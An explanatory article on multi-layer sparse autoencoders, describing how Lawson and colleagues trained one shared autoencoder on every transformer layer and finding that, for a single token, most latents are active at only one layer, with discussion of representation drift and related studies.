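# Multi-layer sparse autoencoders for tracing features across transformer depth

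## The problem of following features between layers, and where the paper came from

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a language model's internal activity at one layer as a short list of simpler parts. A multi-layer sparse autoencoder (MLSAE) uses one set of parts for all layers, so researchers can look for the same part at every depth. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* to study how information moves through transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. They expected a part that appeared at one layer to persist into later ones, but for any one word, most parts appeared at a single layer.

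### The residual stream

A language model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token position a vector, meaning a list of numbers. In Pythia-70m, the smallest model that Lawson and colleagues studied, the list is 512 numbers long. The vector then goes through a stack of layers, also called transformer blocks. Each block has two components. Self-attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately. Neither component replaces the vector. Each computes something and adds it on:

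x₄ = x₃ + a₄ + m₄

Here x₃ is the vector after block 3, and a₄ and m₄ are what block 4's attention and MLP add to it. Since x₃ is a sum of the same kind, x₄ equals the starting vector plus everything that blocks 1 to 4 added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Its value at one token and one layer is an activation vector.

One of the paper's test prompts, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave", shows why the residual stream matters. To continue it well, a model has to work out that Mary is the recipient. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small does this, and found that some attention components detect the repeated name and later ones use that result to copy the other name. The result passes from the earlier components to the later ones through the residual stream, which blocks are said to "write to" and "read from". Lawson and colleagues cite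 this kind of finding as a reason to expect similar activation vectors at neighbouring layers.

### Features, superposition and the ordinary SAE

Each of the 512 numbers means little on its own. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) call this problem polysemanticity, meaning that a single neuron responds in several unrelated contexts. They suspect the cause is superposition. A feature is a property of the text that the model represents, such as "this passage is in French". Under superposition, the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in the space of activations. A 512-dimensional space can hold only 512 directions at right angles to each other, but it can hold many more that are nearly at right angles. As long as few features are present at any one token, the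 small overlaps between these directions cause little interference.

The idea that directions carry meaning is older than transformers. Its best-known illustration is the word-vector sum King − Man + Woman = Queen. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah separates two claims that had been treated as one. The first is that every feature is one-dimensional, and the second is that features combine by addition and become more intense by scaling, however many dimensions each has. Olah thinks the second claim is more fundamental, and that most interpretability work could remain valid even if the first is false. An ordinary SAE relies on both claims, because each of its units has exactly one direction.

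These units are called latents, and an SAE uses them in three steps. The encoder, a learned matrix, turns the activation vector into one score per latent. A sparsity rule then sets nearly all the scores to zero. The decoder multiplies each nonzero score by that latent's decoder vector, which is the latent's direction, and adds the results. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder until the sum is close to the original vector.

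Take an activation vector of only three numbers, (1.28, 1.54, 3.00), and an SAE with four latents, of which the two with the highest scores stay active. To keep the arithmetic short, let each score be the dot product of the activation vector with the latent's decoder vector. (A real SAE learns its encoder separately.)

| Latent | Decoder vector | Score | Adds to the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
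| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1.28 | nothing |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 1.54 | nothing |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 3.00 | (0, 0, 3.00) |
| 4 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2.00 | (1.20, 1.60, 0) |

The reconstruction is (1.20, 1.60, 3.00), with a squared error of 0.01. Latents 1 and 2 have fairly high scores mainly because their directions overlap with that of latent 4. This interference comes with superposition, and the sparsity rule discards it. At the paper's default settings for Pythia-70m, there are 32,768 latents for the 512 numbers, and up to 32 can be active at once.

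### Why separate autoencoders are hard to join up

Researchers usually train a separate SAE for each layer they study. The numbering of the latents in each SAE is arbitrary, because swapping two latents along with their weights leaves the reconstruction unchanged. So latent 512 at layer 3 and latent 512 at layer 4 share a number but have no other built-in link.

This complicates circuit analysis, which looks for the small part of a network that produces a particular behaviour and tries to describe it as a chain of causes. Suppose latent 512 is active at layer 3 and latent 20,407 at layer 4. The second may represent the same feature as the first, passed along unchanged, or a new feature that block 4 computed from it, and these would be very different circuits. Lawson and colleagues point out that there is no straightforward automatic way to find which latents correspond.

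One remedy is to match latents afterwards by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Suppose the SAE at the next layer has a latent with decoder vector (0.5, 0.7, 0.5). Its similarity is about 0.86 to latent 4 in the table and about 0.50 to latent 3. It could be latent 4 slightly moved or a blend of the two, and we can't tell which from the similarities alone. A computer can easily compare the more than a billion pairs from two layers with 32,768 latents each, but somebody still has to choose the cut-off for a match. Matching latents by when they are active can also produce false matches, because two latents can be active on the same tokens when one causes the other.

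A feature in one layer's SAE may also have no counterpart in the next layer's. Olah reports that a 13-million-feature SAE that Anthropic trained on one of its Claude models had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods. The model also has information about small coffee shops and street intersections there, and from this Olah estimates that it has at least a hundred times more features than the SAE resolved. If every SAE captures only some of a model's features, the SAEs at two neighbouring layers may well capture different ones. A feature that seems to vanish between layers might then still be in the model but missing from the second SAE.

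Better matching would not solve a harder version of the problem, cross-layer superposition. Lawson and colleagues use the term to mean that a few features at different layers, active at the same time, together encode one concept. Even a perfect table of matches between layers would then list those features separately. They draw the idea from *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the May 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet by Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, and from "The Next Five Hurdles", a note in the same July 2024 update. In that note, Olah judged that work on superposition had come far enough to ask which obstacles would come next. The MLSAE takes in one layer's vector at a time, so it is aimed at the matching problem. Lawson and colleagues grant that an autoencoder that takes in all the layers together, much as later crosscoders take in several, might suit cross-layer superposition better.

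### Two expectations about depth

A shared set of latents is most useful if a feature looks much the same at different depths. There is some reason to think that it does, because each block adds its output to the residual stream. If block 3 adds a feature's direction and no later block cancels it, the direction remains in the stream at every later layer. A latent with that direction should then switch on at layer 3 and stay on, as Lawson and colleagues expected.

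The rival possibility is that the direction standing for a given feature changes with depth, which they call representation drift. Later blocks can cancel a direction and write the same information along another. Small changes can add up. If a direction has a similarity of 0.96 with its predecessor at each layer and keeps turning the same way, its similarity to the original after five layers is about 0.15. Lawson and colleagues found that neighbouring layers have similar activation vectors, but this calculation suggests that similarity between neighbours cannot rule out drift over a longer stretch.

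The information the model represents at a position can also change between layers. Lawson and colleagues suggest that in early layers the vector probably encodes mostly the token itself and its place in the text, while in later layers it encodes more complex properties of the context that attention has brought in. There might therefore be no reason for some features to persist through every layer.

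A latent can also switch off while its direction remains in the residual stream. The sparsity rule keeps only the highest-scoring latents, so when a later block adds several stronger features, a weaker one can be excluded without being erased. An inactive latent is therefore weaker evidence of lost information than it first appears.

The paper's emphasis shifted between the two expectations as it developed. In the abstract of an early version, the authors wrote that they "expected to, and did, find" features active at several layers, and added that for a single prompt a feature was far more likely to be active at one. The final abstract focuses on the expectation that failed. In the conclusion, the authors name drift as a significant obstacle to finding meaningful variables with SAEs, perhaps together with the growing size of the changes that blocks make.

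### Publication history and the link to MATS

Tim Lawson, Lucy Farnik, Conor Houghton and Laurence Aitchison, all of the University of Bristol, posted the first version of *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) as a preprint on 6 September 2024 and the last revision on 24 February 2025. In between, they presented the work at a workshop on interpretable AI at NeurIPS 2024, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The full paper, *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2025), came out at another, ICLR 2025, held in Singapore from 24 to 28 April. For lack of time, the early version covered MLSAEs for only two small models, Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m. The final version adds larger models, new measures of how far a latent spreads over the layers, and a test that tries to correct for drift.

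The paper also has a limited connection to MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) through its second author, Farnik. MATS is a ten-week fellowship, based in Berkeley, in which new AI safety researchers work under experienced mentors. Farnik's CV lists a MATS place from November 2023 to July 2024 in the stream of Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind. Farnik worked there on SAE-based circuit analysis under Nanda and a DeepMind colleague, Arthur Conmy. The CV also lists a $41,000 grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, dated April 2024, for research on "sparse circuit discovery during MATS".

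Farnik described the aim of that research in a progress update on the crowdfunding site Manifund. The update is on the page for an earlier project, *Discovering latent goals (mechanistic interpretability PhD salary)*, about how language models represent goals. That had proved too difficult, and Farnik had turned to how models represent intermediate results and pass them between layers, which Farnik called "inter-layer interpretability". Farnik wanted to know whether one could trace a circuit like the one for John and Mary using SAE features at different layers as the units to remove and test, and was working on this in MATS under Nanda. Doing this with separately trained SAEs requires deciding which features correspond across layers.

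So the question is plainly closely related to the MLSAE paper's, and the preprint appeared within about two months of the end of Farnik's MATS place. There is little evidence of a more formal connection. In the acknowledgements, Lawson and colleagues credit the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Interactive Artificial Intelligence, which supported Lawson and Farnik, along with Bristol's Advanced Computing Research Centre and a Dr Stewart, whose philanthropy helped pay for the computing. They mention neither MATS nor the Long-Term Future Fund, and neither Nanda nor Conmy is an author.

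MATS credits papers to its fellows. It lists Dunefsky and Chlenski as fellows on their 2024 paper with Nanda about transcoders, which are networks that imitate a model's MLPs. Its research page features the SAE paper by Cunningham and colleagues in the same way. Searches by title and author found no MATS entry for the MLSAE paper, but this is only weak evidence that MATS did not sponsor it, because the page shows a selection of featured and recent work. Given the paper's acknowledgements, its link to MATS is best described as a co-author and a shared question, and there is no basis for calling it MATS-sponsored.

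The question had a home in Bristol too. Farnik began a PhD there in September 2023, before the MATS place, with Aitchison as supervisor. The Farnik, in *Lucy Farnik*|

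## How one autoencoder is trained on every layer

Like an ordinary SAE, an MLSAE has an encoder, a sparsity rule, a decoder and one hidden layer of latents. Only its training data is "multi-layer". In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson and colleagues collect the activation vector after every transformer block and treat each one as a separate training example. This is equivalent to training one SAE per layer with the same weights shared across all of them. The input doesn't include which layer it came from, so if a latent is active at both layer 2 and layer 5, the same encoder rule activated it both times.

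### Encoder, decoder and loss

Let x be an activation vector of d numbers, and let the MLSAE have n latents. The encoder and decoder are:

h = ReLU(TopK(W_enc(x − b)))

x̂ = W_dec h + b

Here b is a learned vector that roughly represents a typical activation, so the latents only need to encode how x differs from it. W_enc and W_dec are the encoder and decoder matrices, and h lists the activation strength of every latent. TopK enforces sparsity by keeping the k largest scores and setting the rest to zero. ReLU then sets any remaining negative scores to zero, though these are rare.

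The paper's encoder formula subtracts b after the multiplication. That looks like a typo, because b has d numbers and the multiplication produces n scores. Subtracting b first, as above, is the usual order, and *Group-SAE* (Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues, 2024), an independent study of SAEs shared between layers, uses it too.

Training mainly minimises the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

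FVU = ‖x − x̂‖² / Var(x)

An FVU of 0.1 means that the reconstruction misses a tenth of the variance. The mean squared error is a more common choice, but it isn't divided by the variance, so training with it would concentrate on later layers, where activation vectors are longer. Suppose the vectors have a variance of 10 at an early layer and 1,000 at a late one, and the reconstruction misses 10% of each. The squared errors are then 1 and 100, while the FVU is 0.1 at both layers. *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders*, a forum post, reports that SAEs trained without such a correction had a much higher loss in deeper layers.

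The TopK rule has a side effect. A latent outside the top k adds nothing to the reconstruction, so the FVU gives training no signal for improving it, and it may stay inactive for good. Lawson and colleagues count a latent as dead once it has gone 10 million tokens without being active at any layer. To revive dead latents they borrow an extra loss term from Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI. It takes what the main reconstruction missed, e = x − x̂, and uses the highest-scoring dead latents to build an approximation of it, ê. The full loss is:

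L = FVU + (1/32) ‖e − ê‖²

The extra term is still a plain squared error, so late layers weigh more heavily in it, which seems to have affected training. At the largest expansion factors, the share of dead latents fluctuated, and when it rose, the FVU at the last layer got worse. The authors attribute this to the large scale of the vectors there.

### The numbers for Pythia-70m

Pythia-70m has six layers, and its activation vectors have 512 numbers each. The default expansion factor gives the MLSAE 64 latents for each of those numbers, or 32,768 in total. At the default sparsity, 32 latents can be active for any vector, which is about one in a thousand. The encoder and decoder matrices have 16.8 million parameters each, so together they are nearly half the size of the language model.

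Lawson and colleagues train the MLSAE on one billion tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection, excluding its copyrighted Books3 portion. Each token supplies six activation vectors, one per layer, which yields about six billion training examples. Each update uses 131,072 tokens, or about 786,000 vectors split equally among the layers, for a total of roughly 7,600 updates. After each update, they rescale every decoder vector to length 1 so that activation strengths are comparable across latents.

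Training one MLSAE on six billion vectors takes about as much compute as training six single-layer SAEs on a billion vectors each, but it leaves 32,768 latents to interpret instead of 196,608. Most training runs took 12 to 24 hours on one consumer graphics card, and the largest took up to three days on a data-centre card. To reduce compute, Ghilardi and colleagues draw one layer at random for each token, so their shared SAEs train on a billion vectors however many layers they cover.

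### Separate examples or one long vector

Lawson and colleagues call their design "data-stacked" because it treats the vectors from different layers as separate training examples. For Pythia-70m, a "feature-stacked" design would join the six vectors at each token end to end, giving one billion vectors of length 3,072 instead of six billion of length 512. Lawson and colleagues started with the feature-stacked design but dropped it.

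The main reason for not encoding all the layers jointly was that this produces only one set of activation strengths per token, so a researcher could not plot a latent's activity against depth or see it appear at one layer and disappear at another. That reason would have been enough, since the purpose of the project was to track latents across layers.

They also objected that one has to compute every layer's activations before getting any latents, which makes it harder to score the reconstruction in the usual single-layer way. This seems a smaller problem, since one could split the reconstructed vector into its six layers and score each one. The comparison with single-layer SAEs would still be uneven, because the encoder would have had all six layers as input. Finally, they questioned whether a joint description makes sense, given how much the information at one position can change between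 layers.

The data-stacked design is poorly suited to cross-layer superposition. It also gives each latent a single decoder vector, so a latent can track a feature across layers only while the feature's direction stays roughly the same. In a feature-stacked SAE, each latent's decoder vector has a separate part for each layer, and these parts can point in different directions. Crosscoders later adopted this design.

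In an MLSAE, a feature that lasts through all six layers takes one of the 32 places at every layer, or 6 of the 192 available per token, whereas a feature-stacked SAE would need only one latent for it. However, the MLSAE's loss has no term that rewards using the same latent at neighbouring layers. If latents persist, it is because the vectors at those layers are alike, which makes the MLSAE a fairer test of persistence than a method that assumes it.

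### How well the MLSAE reconstructs each model

A latent's activity over depth means little if the MLSAE reconstructs the layers badly. Lawson and colleagues therefore measured the FVU on a million test tokens, as well as how much the reconstructions worsen the model's predictions. For the second measure, they replaced the activation vectors at one layer with their reconstructions, ran the rest of the model, and recorded the rise in cross-entropy loss. This loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the actual next token. A rise of 0.565 means the geometric mean of this probability over tokens falls to about 57% of its former value.

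| Model | FVU | Rise in cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.097 | 0.565 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.106 | 0.432 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.081 | 0.414 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.095 | 0.404 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.106 | 0.487 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.093 | 0.759 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.210 | 1.483 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.299 | 0.347 |

Within the Pythia family, the FVU stays between 0.08 and 0.11, with no clear trend by size. The error is about twice as high on Gemma and three times as high on Llama, the two newer models. The Gemma MLSAE improved so slowly that its training was extended to about 2.5 billion tokens. Even then, its reconstructions raised the loss by 1.483, which cuts the probability of the right token to about 23% of what it was. It may still be undertrained. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), Google DeepMind's public collection of single-layer SAEs for the Gemma 2 models,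 used 4 to 16 billion tokens to train each SAE.

Llama has the highest FVU in the table and the smallest rise in loss, so a low FVU doesn't guarantee that a reconstruction keeps the information the model uses. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that even a small error in the residual stream can have a large effect because earlier layers reach later ones only through it. That would help explain why the losses are high in general, but not the gap between Gemma and Llama.

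### Is it as good as a separate SAE for each layer?

Lawson and colleagues call the MLSAE's performance "comparable" to that of single-layer SAEs. To check, they trained single-layer SAEs on Pythia-70m, 160m and 410m with the same settings. The results for Pythia-70m are below, with layers counted from 1 (the paper counts from 0). "Own SAE" means the SAE trained on that layer alone.

| Layer | FVU, own SAE | FVU, MLSAE | Loss rise, own SAE | Loss rise, MLSAE |
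|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.067 | 0.069 | 0.182 | 0.161 |
| 2 | 0.101 | 0.112 | 0.254 | 0.230 |
| 3 | 0.102 | 0.121 | 0.542 | 0.644 |
| 4 | 0.091 | 0.104 | 0.499 | 0.502 |
| 5 | 0.136 | 0.137 | 0.369 | 0.432 |

Averaged over these five layers, the MLSAE's FVU is about 9% higher than that of the separate SAEs, and its rise in loss is about 7% higher. At the first two layers, it raises the loss slightly less than they do. The average differences are small given that the five separate SAEs have five times as many latents in total, so "comparable" is a fair description for these layers of this model.

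The same experiment shows why an SAE trained on one layer can't be used on every layer. On a neighbouring layer, the single-layer SAEs had an FVU between 0.30 and 0.47, several times their error on the layer they were trained on. The SAE from layer 5 had an FVU of 0.865 on layer 1, which is not much better than always predicting the average vector.

Lawson and colleagues left the sixth and last layer out of the comparison because its vectors represent only the model's next-token prediction, with no further computation to come, and they expected this different structure to distort comparisons between layers. Ghilardi and colleagues also excluded the last layer after finding a distinct pattern of errors there, and concluded that it needs its own SAE. The reason is sound, but leaving the layer out makes the MLSAE look better than it should, because the MLSAE does train on that layer.

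The MLSAE's rise in loss averages 0.394 over the first five layers and 0.565 over all six. If both figures describe the same autoencoder, the rise at the last layer must be about 1.4, more than twice the rise at any other layer. The same arithmetic puts its FVU there at only about 0.04. A direct comparison would have shown whether a single-layer SAE does just as badly on the last layer.

For Pythia-160m and 410m, the paper again reports comparable performance, but it shows the results as colour maps without printed values, so the size of the gap is hard to judge. For the larger models, it relies on published single-layer SAEs, which have different settings. The MLSAE compares less favourably with one such set. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* lists losses between 3.32 and 3.57, against 3.3 for the unmodified model, so the loss rises by about 0.27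 at the worst layer. The MLSAE's average rise on GPT-2 small is 0.759. The published SAEs have the advantage of more active latents at the deeper layers, up to 71 on average. But at the layer where that number is closest to the MLSAE's 32, the rise is still only about 0.14. The troublesome last layer and the choice of test text could each explain part of the difference, so this is a rough, uncontrolled comparison.

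Ghilardi and colleagues ran a more systematic test on Pythia-160m, 410m and 1b. They divided each model's layers into groups and trained one SAE per group, trying every number of groups. A single SAE for all the layers except the last gave the worst reconstruction and damaged predictions the most. With six groups for the 160m and 1b models and nine for the 410m model, the FVU was only about 0.015 higher than with a separate SAE for each layer. However, the single SAE was trained on less data per layer than the MLSAE. Its billion training vectors were split across the layers, so on Pythia-160m each of the 11 layers supplied about an eleventh of what a single-layer SAE received. Its expansion factor was also only 16, a quarter of the MLSAE's default. Sharing latents among all layers therefore seems to do little harm when the SAE is large and gets a full billion vectors from each layer, and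 more harm otherwise.

### Checking for duplicate latents

An MLSAE could reconstruct every layer well by dividing its latents among the layers and learning a separate version of the same feature for each. For example, "this passage is in French" might have one latent for layer 2 and another for layer 4. Researchers would then still have to match latents across layers, even within a single autoencoder, and a feature that persisted across layers would look like several short-lived ones.

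Lawson and colleagues looked for such duplicates by computing the cosine similarity between the decoder vectors of every pair of latents. For Pythia-70m that is about 537 million pairs. They compared the results with two artificial sets:

- **A random control.** This has as many random vectors as there are latents. Their similarities cluster around 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√d, or about 0.044 for Pythia-70m.
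- **A control with planted copies.** This starts from a smaller number of random vectors, n divided by the number of layers, and includes one noisy copy of each for every layer. The noise has the same variance as the original, so half of each copy's variance is shared with its siblings, and their similarity is about 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5.

The planted copies produce a second peak near 0.5, which is visible only on a logarithmic scale because, for Pythia-70m, fewer than one pair in 6,000 consists of two copies of the same vector. The trained latents are much closer to the random control. Their similarities lean slightly positive and include somewhat more extreme values, but high similarities are rare compared with the planted set.

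The paper's nearest-neighbour figures support the same conclusion. On average, a Pythia-70m latent has a similarity of 0.275 with the latent most like it. The expected value is about 0.18 for 32,768 random vectors of the same dimension, and at least about 0.5 for the planted set. The autoencoder is therefore very unlikely to have learned a separate close copy of every feature for each layer.

Less regular duplication could still go undetected. The planted control is the extreme case, in which every feature has a copy at every layer. If only a few hundred features had copies, the extra pairs might be hidden in the slightly heavy tail that the paper reports. The paper also doesn't report whether the most similar pairs are active at different layers, which would distinguish duplicates from closely related features at the same layer.

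Duplicate latents are even harder to detect when their decoder directions differ. With drift like that in the earlier example, a test that compares decoder vectors would find almost no similarity between a feature's first-layer latent and its last-layer latent. Detecting such duplicates would require comparing the inputs that activate each latent, for instance by checking whether both are active on French text. Representation drift would produce this kind of duplicate, making latents look more specific to single layers than the features they represent are.

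## Whether features stay active across layers

The expectation that latents would persist across layers came from a measurement in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*. Lawson and colleagues subtracted each layer's average activation vector, so that a component common to all tokens would not inflate the result, then computed the cosine similarity between each token's vectors at neighbouring layers for 10 million test tokens. The vectors were fairly similar, and more so in larger models. If the vector barely changes from one layer to the next, the latents that describe it should barely change either.

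But the residual stream can change more between layers than a high similarity suggests. Suppose a block adds a vector that is half as long as the residual stream and at right angles to it. The similarity between the old stream and the new one is 1/√(1 + 0.5²), or about 0.89, yet a fifth of the new stream's squared length comes from the added vector. The MLSAE may need several of its 32 active latents to describe that fifth, and each one replaces a latent that was active before.

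### Many tokens and a single prompt

Lawson and colleagues plotted the layers at which each latent was active. Most latents were active at several layers over the 10 million tokens, but at only one layer on the single prompt about John and Mary. The two results are compatible because a latent can be active at layer 2 for one token and at layer 5 for another.

To put numbers on this, they defined a layer distribution, which is the share of a latent's activation that falls at each layer. For one latent and one token:

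share at layer ℓ = (activation at layer ℓ) / (total activation over all layers)

A latent with activations of 0, 3, 1, 0, 0 and 0 over six layers has 75% of its total activation at layer 2 and 25% at layer 3. The variance of the layer number under this distribution measures how spread out the latent's activity is across layers. It is zero if the latent is active at only one layer.

Here are two made-up latents in a six-layer model. Each is equally strong wherever it is active.

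| Latent | Token A | Token B | Variance within a token | Variance over both tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching | layer 1 | layer 4 | 0 | 2.25 | 0 |
| Persistent | layers 1 to 4 | layers 1 to 4 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1 |

Both latents have an average layer of 2.5. The switching latent is always 1.5 layers from that average, so its variance over both tokens is 1.5² = 2.25. The persistent latent is sometimes only half a layer away, so its variance is only 1.25. The latent that never persists therefore has the larger variance across tokens, and only the variance within a token shows which latent persists.

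The paper uses two ratios:

- **Aggregate ratio** = the average latent's variance over many tokens, divided by the variance over all latents together.
- **Single-token ratio** = the average variance within one token, divided by the average latent's variance over many tokens.

The aggregate ratio is low when latents specialise in particular layers. It would be zero if, for example, one latent were active only at layer 1 and another only at layer 4. Lawson and colleagues found values between 54% and 88%, rising with model size in the Pythia family, so most latents are not tied to a particular layer. The abstract interprets the rise to mean that latents in larger models are more likely to be active at multiple layers, but the switching latent shows that this can happen without any latent persisting across layers.

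The single-token ratio was about 1% to 10%. According to the abstract, the variance over many tokens is "about two orders of magnitude greater" than for a single token. That fits a ratio of 1%, but a ratio of 10% means only a tenfold difference. An earlier revision that covered just four Pythia models put the ratio at about 1%, and the abstract's wording may date from that version.

The paper also calls this ratio the fraction of a latent's variance "explained by individual tokens", which is easy to misread. The ratio measures the spread across layers within each token. In the usual statistical sense, tokens explain the rest of the variance, which comes from different tokens having different average layers. At a ratio of 1%, differences between tokens account for the other 99%.

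### What a low ratio means in a deep model

The single-token ratio also depends on how many layers the model has. A latent that is equally active at m layers in a row has a variance of (m² − 1)/12 whatever the model's depth, while the variance it is compared with grows roughly with the square of the depth. The table below shows what the ratio would be if every latent stayed active for a fixed number of layers at each token. It assumes that activation spreads evenly over the layers and that the aggregate ratio is 54% in the six-layer model and 80% in the 24-layer model.

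| Layers in a row | Variance within a token | Ratio, 6-layer model | Ratio, 24-layer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 16% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 42% | 1.7% |
| 7 | 4.00 | not possible | 10% |

If latents in a six-layer model such as Pythia-70m typically stayed active for two layers, the ratio would be above 10%. In a 24-layer model such as Pythia-410m, latents could stay active for two or three consecutive layers at a ratio of 1%, and for about seven at 10%. Ratios this low still rule out latents that switch on early and stay on to the end. But for the deeper models, the stronger claim that most latents are active at exactly one layer depends on the plots for a single prompt.

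### Other measures of spread

Variance is an imperfect measure of how many layers a latent is active in. A latent active in layers 1 and 6 has a higher variance than one active in layers 3, 4 and 5, even though it is active in fewer layers. Lawson and colleagues chose variance because they expected latents to be active in consecutive layers, and they added two other measures as a check.

One measure of how a latent's activation is spread across layers is entropy, which is zero when all the activation is at one layer and highest when it is equal at every layer. Entropy doesn't depend on the order of the layers. The other measure is the fraction of the model's layers at which the latent is active on at least 10,000 of the 10 million tokens.

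The measures give conflicting results as the expansion factor, and so the number of latents, increases. The aggregate ratio rises, while entropy and the count of active layers fall. The September 2024 preprint had reported little dependence on the expansion factor.

The disagreement about entropy is possible because variance and entropy measure different things. The switching latent in the example has a higher variance than the persistent one but half its entropy (ln 2 compared with ln 4). If extra latents concentrated activation more at a few widely separated layers, variance could rise while entropy fell.

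The count of active layers probably falls simply because each latent is active less often when there are more latents. With the default settings on Pythia-70m, 32 of 32,768 latents are active for each vector, so over 10 million tokens the average latent is active about 9,800 times at each layer, just below the threshold of 10,000. Doubling the number of latents halves this average to about 4,900, so fewer layers pass the threshold even if the latents are spread over depth as before. The authors acknowledge that this measure depends strongly on the threshold.

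The same problem affects comparisons between models, because a larger model has more latents at the same expansion factor. The text of the paper's appendix describes the count as falling with the size of the Pythia model, but a figure caption there reports no clear trend. Entropy rises slightly with model size, which agrees with the aggregate ratio.

These checks affect the claim that latents are active at several layers over many tokens. They provide little evidence about persistence, since both measures pool each latent's activations over the whole sample. Counting the consecutive layers at which a latent stays active for one token would measure persistence more directly.

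### Translating the layers into a common basis

Lawson and colleagues tried to correct for representation drift with the tuned lens, which Nora Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023. For each layer, the tuned lens learns an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) that translates the layer's activation vector into the final layer's basis. The map is trained so that the next-token prediction from the translated vector is as close as possible to the model's actual prediction.

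The authors translated every vector before the encoder and reversed the translation after the decoder. They expected this to make latents active at more layers, but the aggregate ratio fell to between 37% and 41%. The single-token ratio rose, except on Pythia-410m, and the plots for the example prompt looked slightly more spread out.

Latents may stay active across slightly more layers after translation, but the rise in the single-token ratio overstates the change. The denominator of this ratio is the variance over many tokens, which is also the numerator of the aggregate ratio. If the aggregate ratio falls from 54% to 40% and the total variance stays the same, the single-token ratio rises by about a third without any latent staying active across more layers.

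The translation also changed what the autoencoder preserved. On Pythia-410m, replacing the original vectors with reconstructions raised cross-entropy loss by 0.827, compared with 0.414 for the ordinary MLSAE. On Pythia-160m, the reconstructions lowered the loss by 0.080. But on all three models tested, the predictions were further from the unmodified model's than with the ordinary MLSAE.

The test is therefore evidence against the simplest version of the drift explanation, in which a change of basis hides long-lasting features and the tuned lens reveals them. It can't rule out drift in general, because the tuned lens is trained to match predictions, which doesn't require it to align the directions of individual features. A feature that matters for a later computation but hardly affects the next token could still be misaligned after translation.

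### Three possible explanations

A latent may represent an intermediate result that the model uses and then replaces. In a comment on LessWrong, the interpretability researcher Wes Gurnee, posting as wesg, agreed with another user that models probably refine features gradually from layer to layer. Gurnee worried that SAEs would then have to use many of their latents for "half baked" features. Gradual refinement would also explain why the layer where a latent is active varies with the token, because the model might compute the same result earlier in an easy sentence than in a hard one.

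Studies that match features between separately trained SAEs find more stability across layers. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) cites a finding by Balagansky and colleagues that most residual-stream features stay relatively unchanged across layers. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) reports that 86.8% of features at the first layer of GPT-2 small have no close match at the second, but between 60% and 70% of features persist at later steps.

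That second study used a generous cut-off for a match, a cosine similarity of 0.3. In the MLSAE for GPT-2 small, the average latent has a similarity of 0.258 with its nearest neighbour in the same autoencoder, so many unrelated latents could pass. Even a perfect match would show only that both layers can represent the feature, not that it is present at both layers for the same token. The matching studies are therefore closer to the MLSAE's result over many tokens than to its single-token result, which they don't contradict.

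Work outside the MLSAE paper provides good evidence that a concept's direction changes with depth. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) studied 17 concepts in 29 models, using pairs of sentences in which only one expresses the concept. At each layer, the concept's direction was the difference between the average activation vectors of the sentences with and without the concept. Henry divided each model's depth into zones around the layers where these two groups were easiest to tell apart. The directions at the start and end of a zone had an average similarity of only 0.285, whereas noise alone would have given an estimated similarity of 0.970.

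This separates rotation from changing content better than the MLSAE does, because the sentences stay the same at every layer. But the separation isn't complete, because early layers might distinguish the two groups by their wording and later layers by the concept itself, which would also change the direction.

*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) gives similar evidence from steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. In models of 28 to 34 layers, vectors for the same property from different layers were nearly at right angles. One type instead kept a similarity of about 0.4 to 0.5 over 14 to 16 layers.

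Rotation alone doesn't explain the MLSAE results, though. If a feature's direction rotated the same way for every token, the feature would have different latents at different layers, each active only at its own layer, and the aggregate ratio would be low. The observed ratio of 54% to 88% means that the layer at which a latent is active varies widely between tokens.

Rotation could still produce this pattern if the same MLSAE direction represented unrelated features at different layers, such as French at layer 2 and legal language at layer 5. A single latent would then be active at different layers for different tokens without representing one feature. The check for near-duplicate decoder vectors could not detect this, because only one latent is involved.

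The TopK rule can drop a latent while its feature is still in the residual stream, because it keeps only the 32 most active latents and later blocks can add stronger features. Lawson and colleagues make this more likely by rescaling every activation vector to the same variance before encoding it. If later blocks double the vector's length without changing a feature, that feature's share of the rescaled vector falls by half.

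*Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) measured a related effect from token to token at a fixed layer. SAE features sometimes switch off for one token and return at the next, and one cause is that a barely active feature can fall outside the top k. A typical feature had such a gap after 5% to 11% of its runs of activity. Counting these gaps as activity lengthened the runs by 10% to 44%, depending on the layer. If gaps across layers were about as common, they would explain only a small part of the MLSAE result, but they may well be more common, since a whole transformer block separates one layer from the next.

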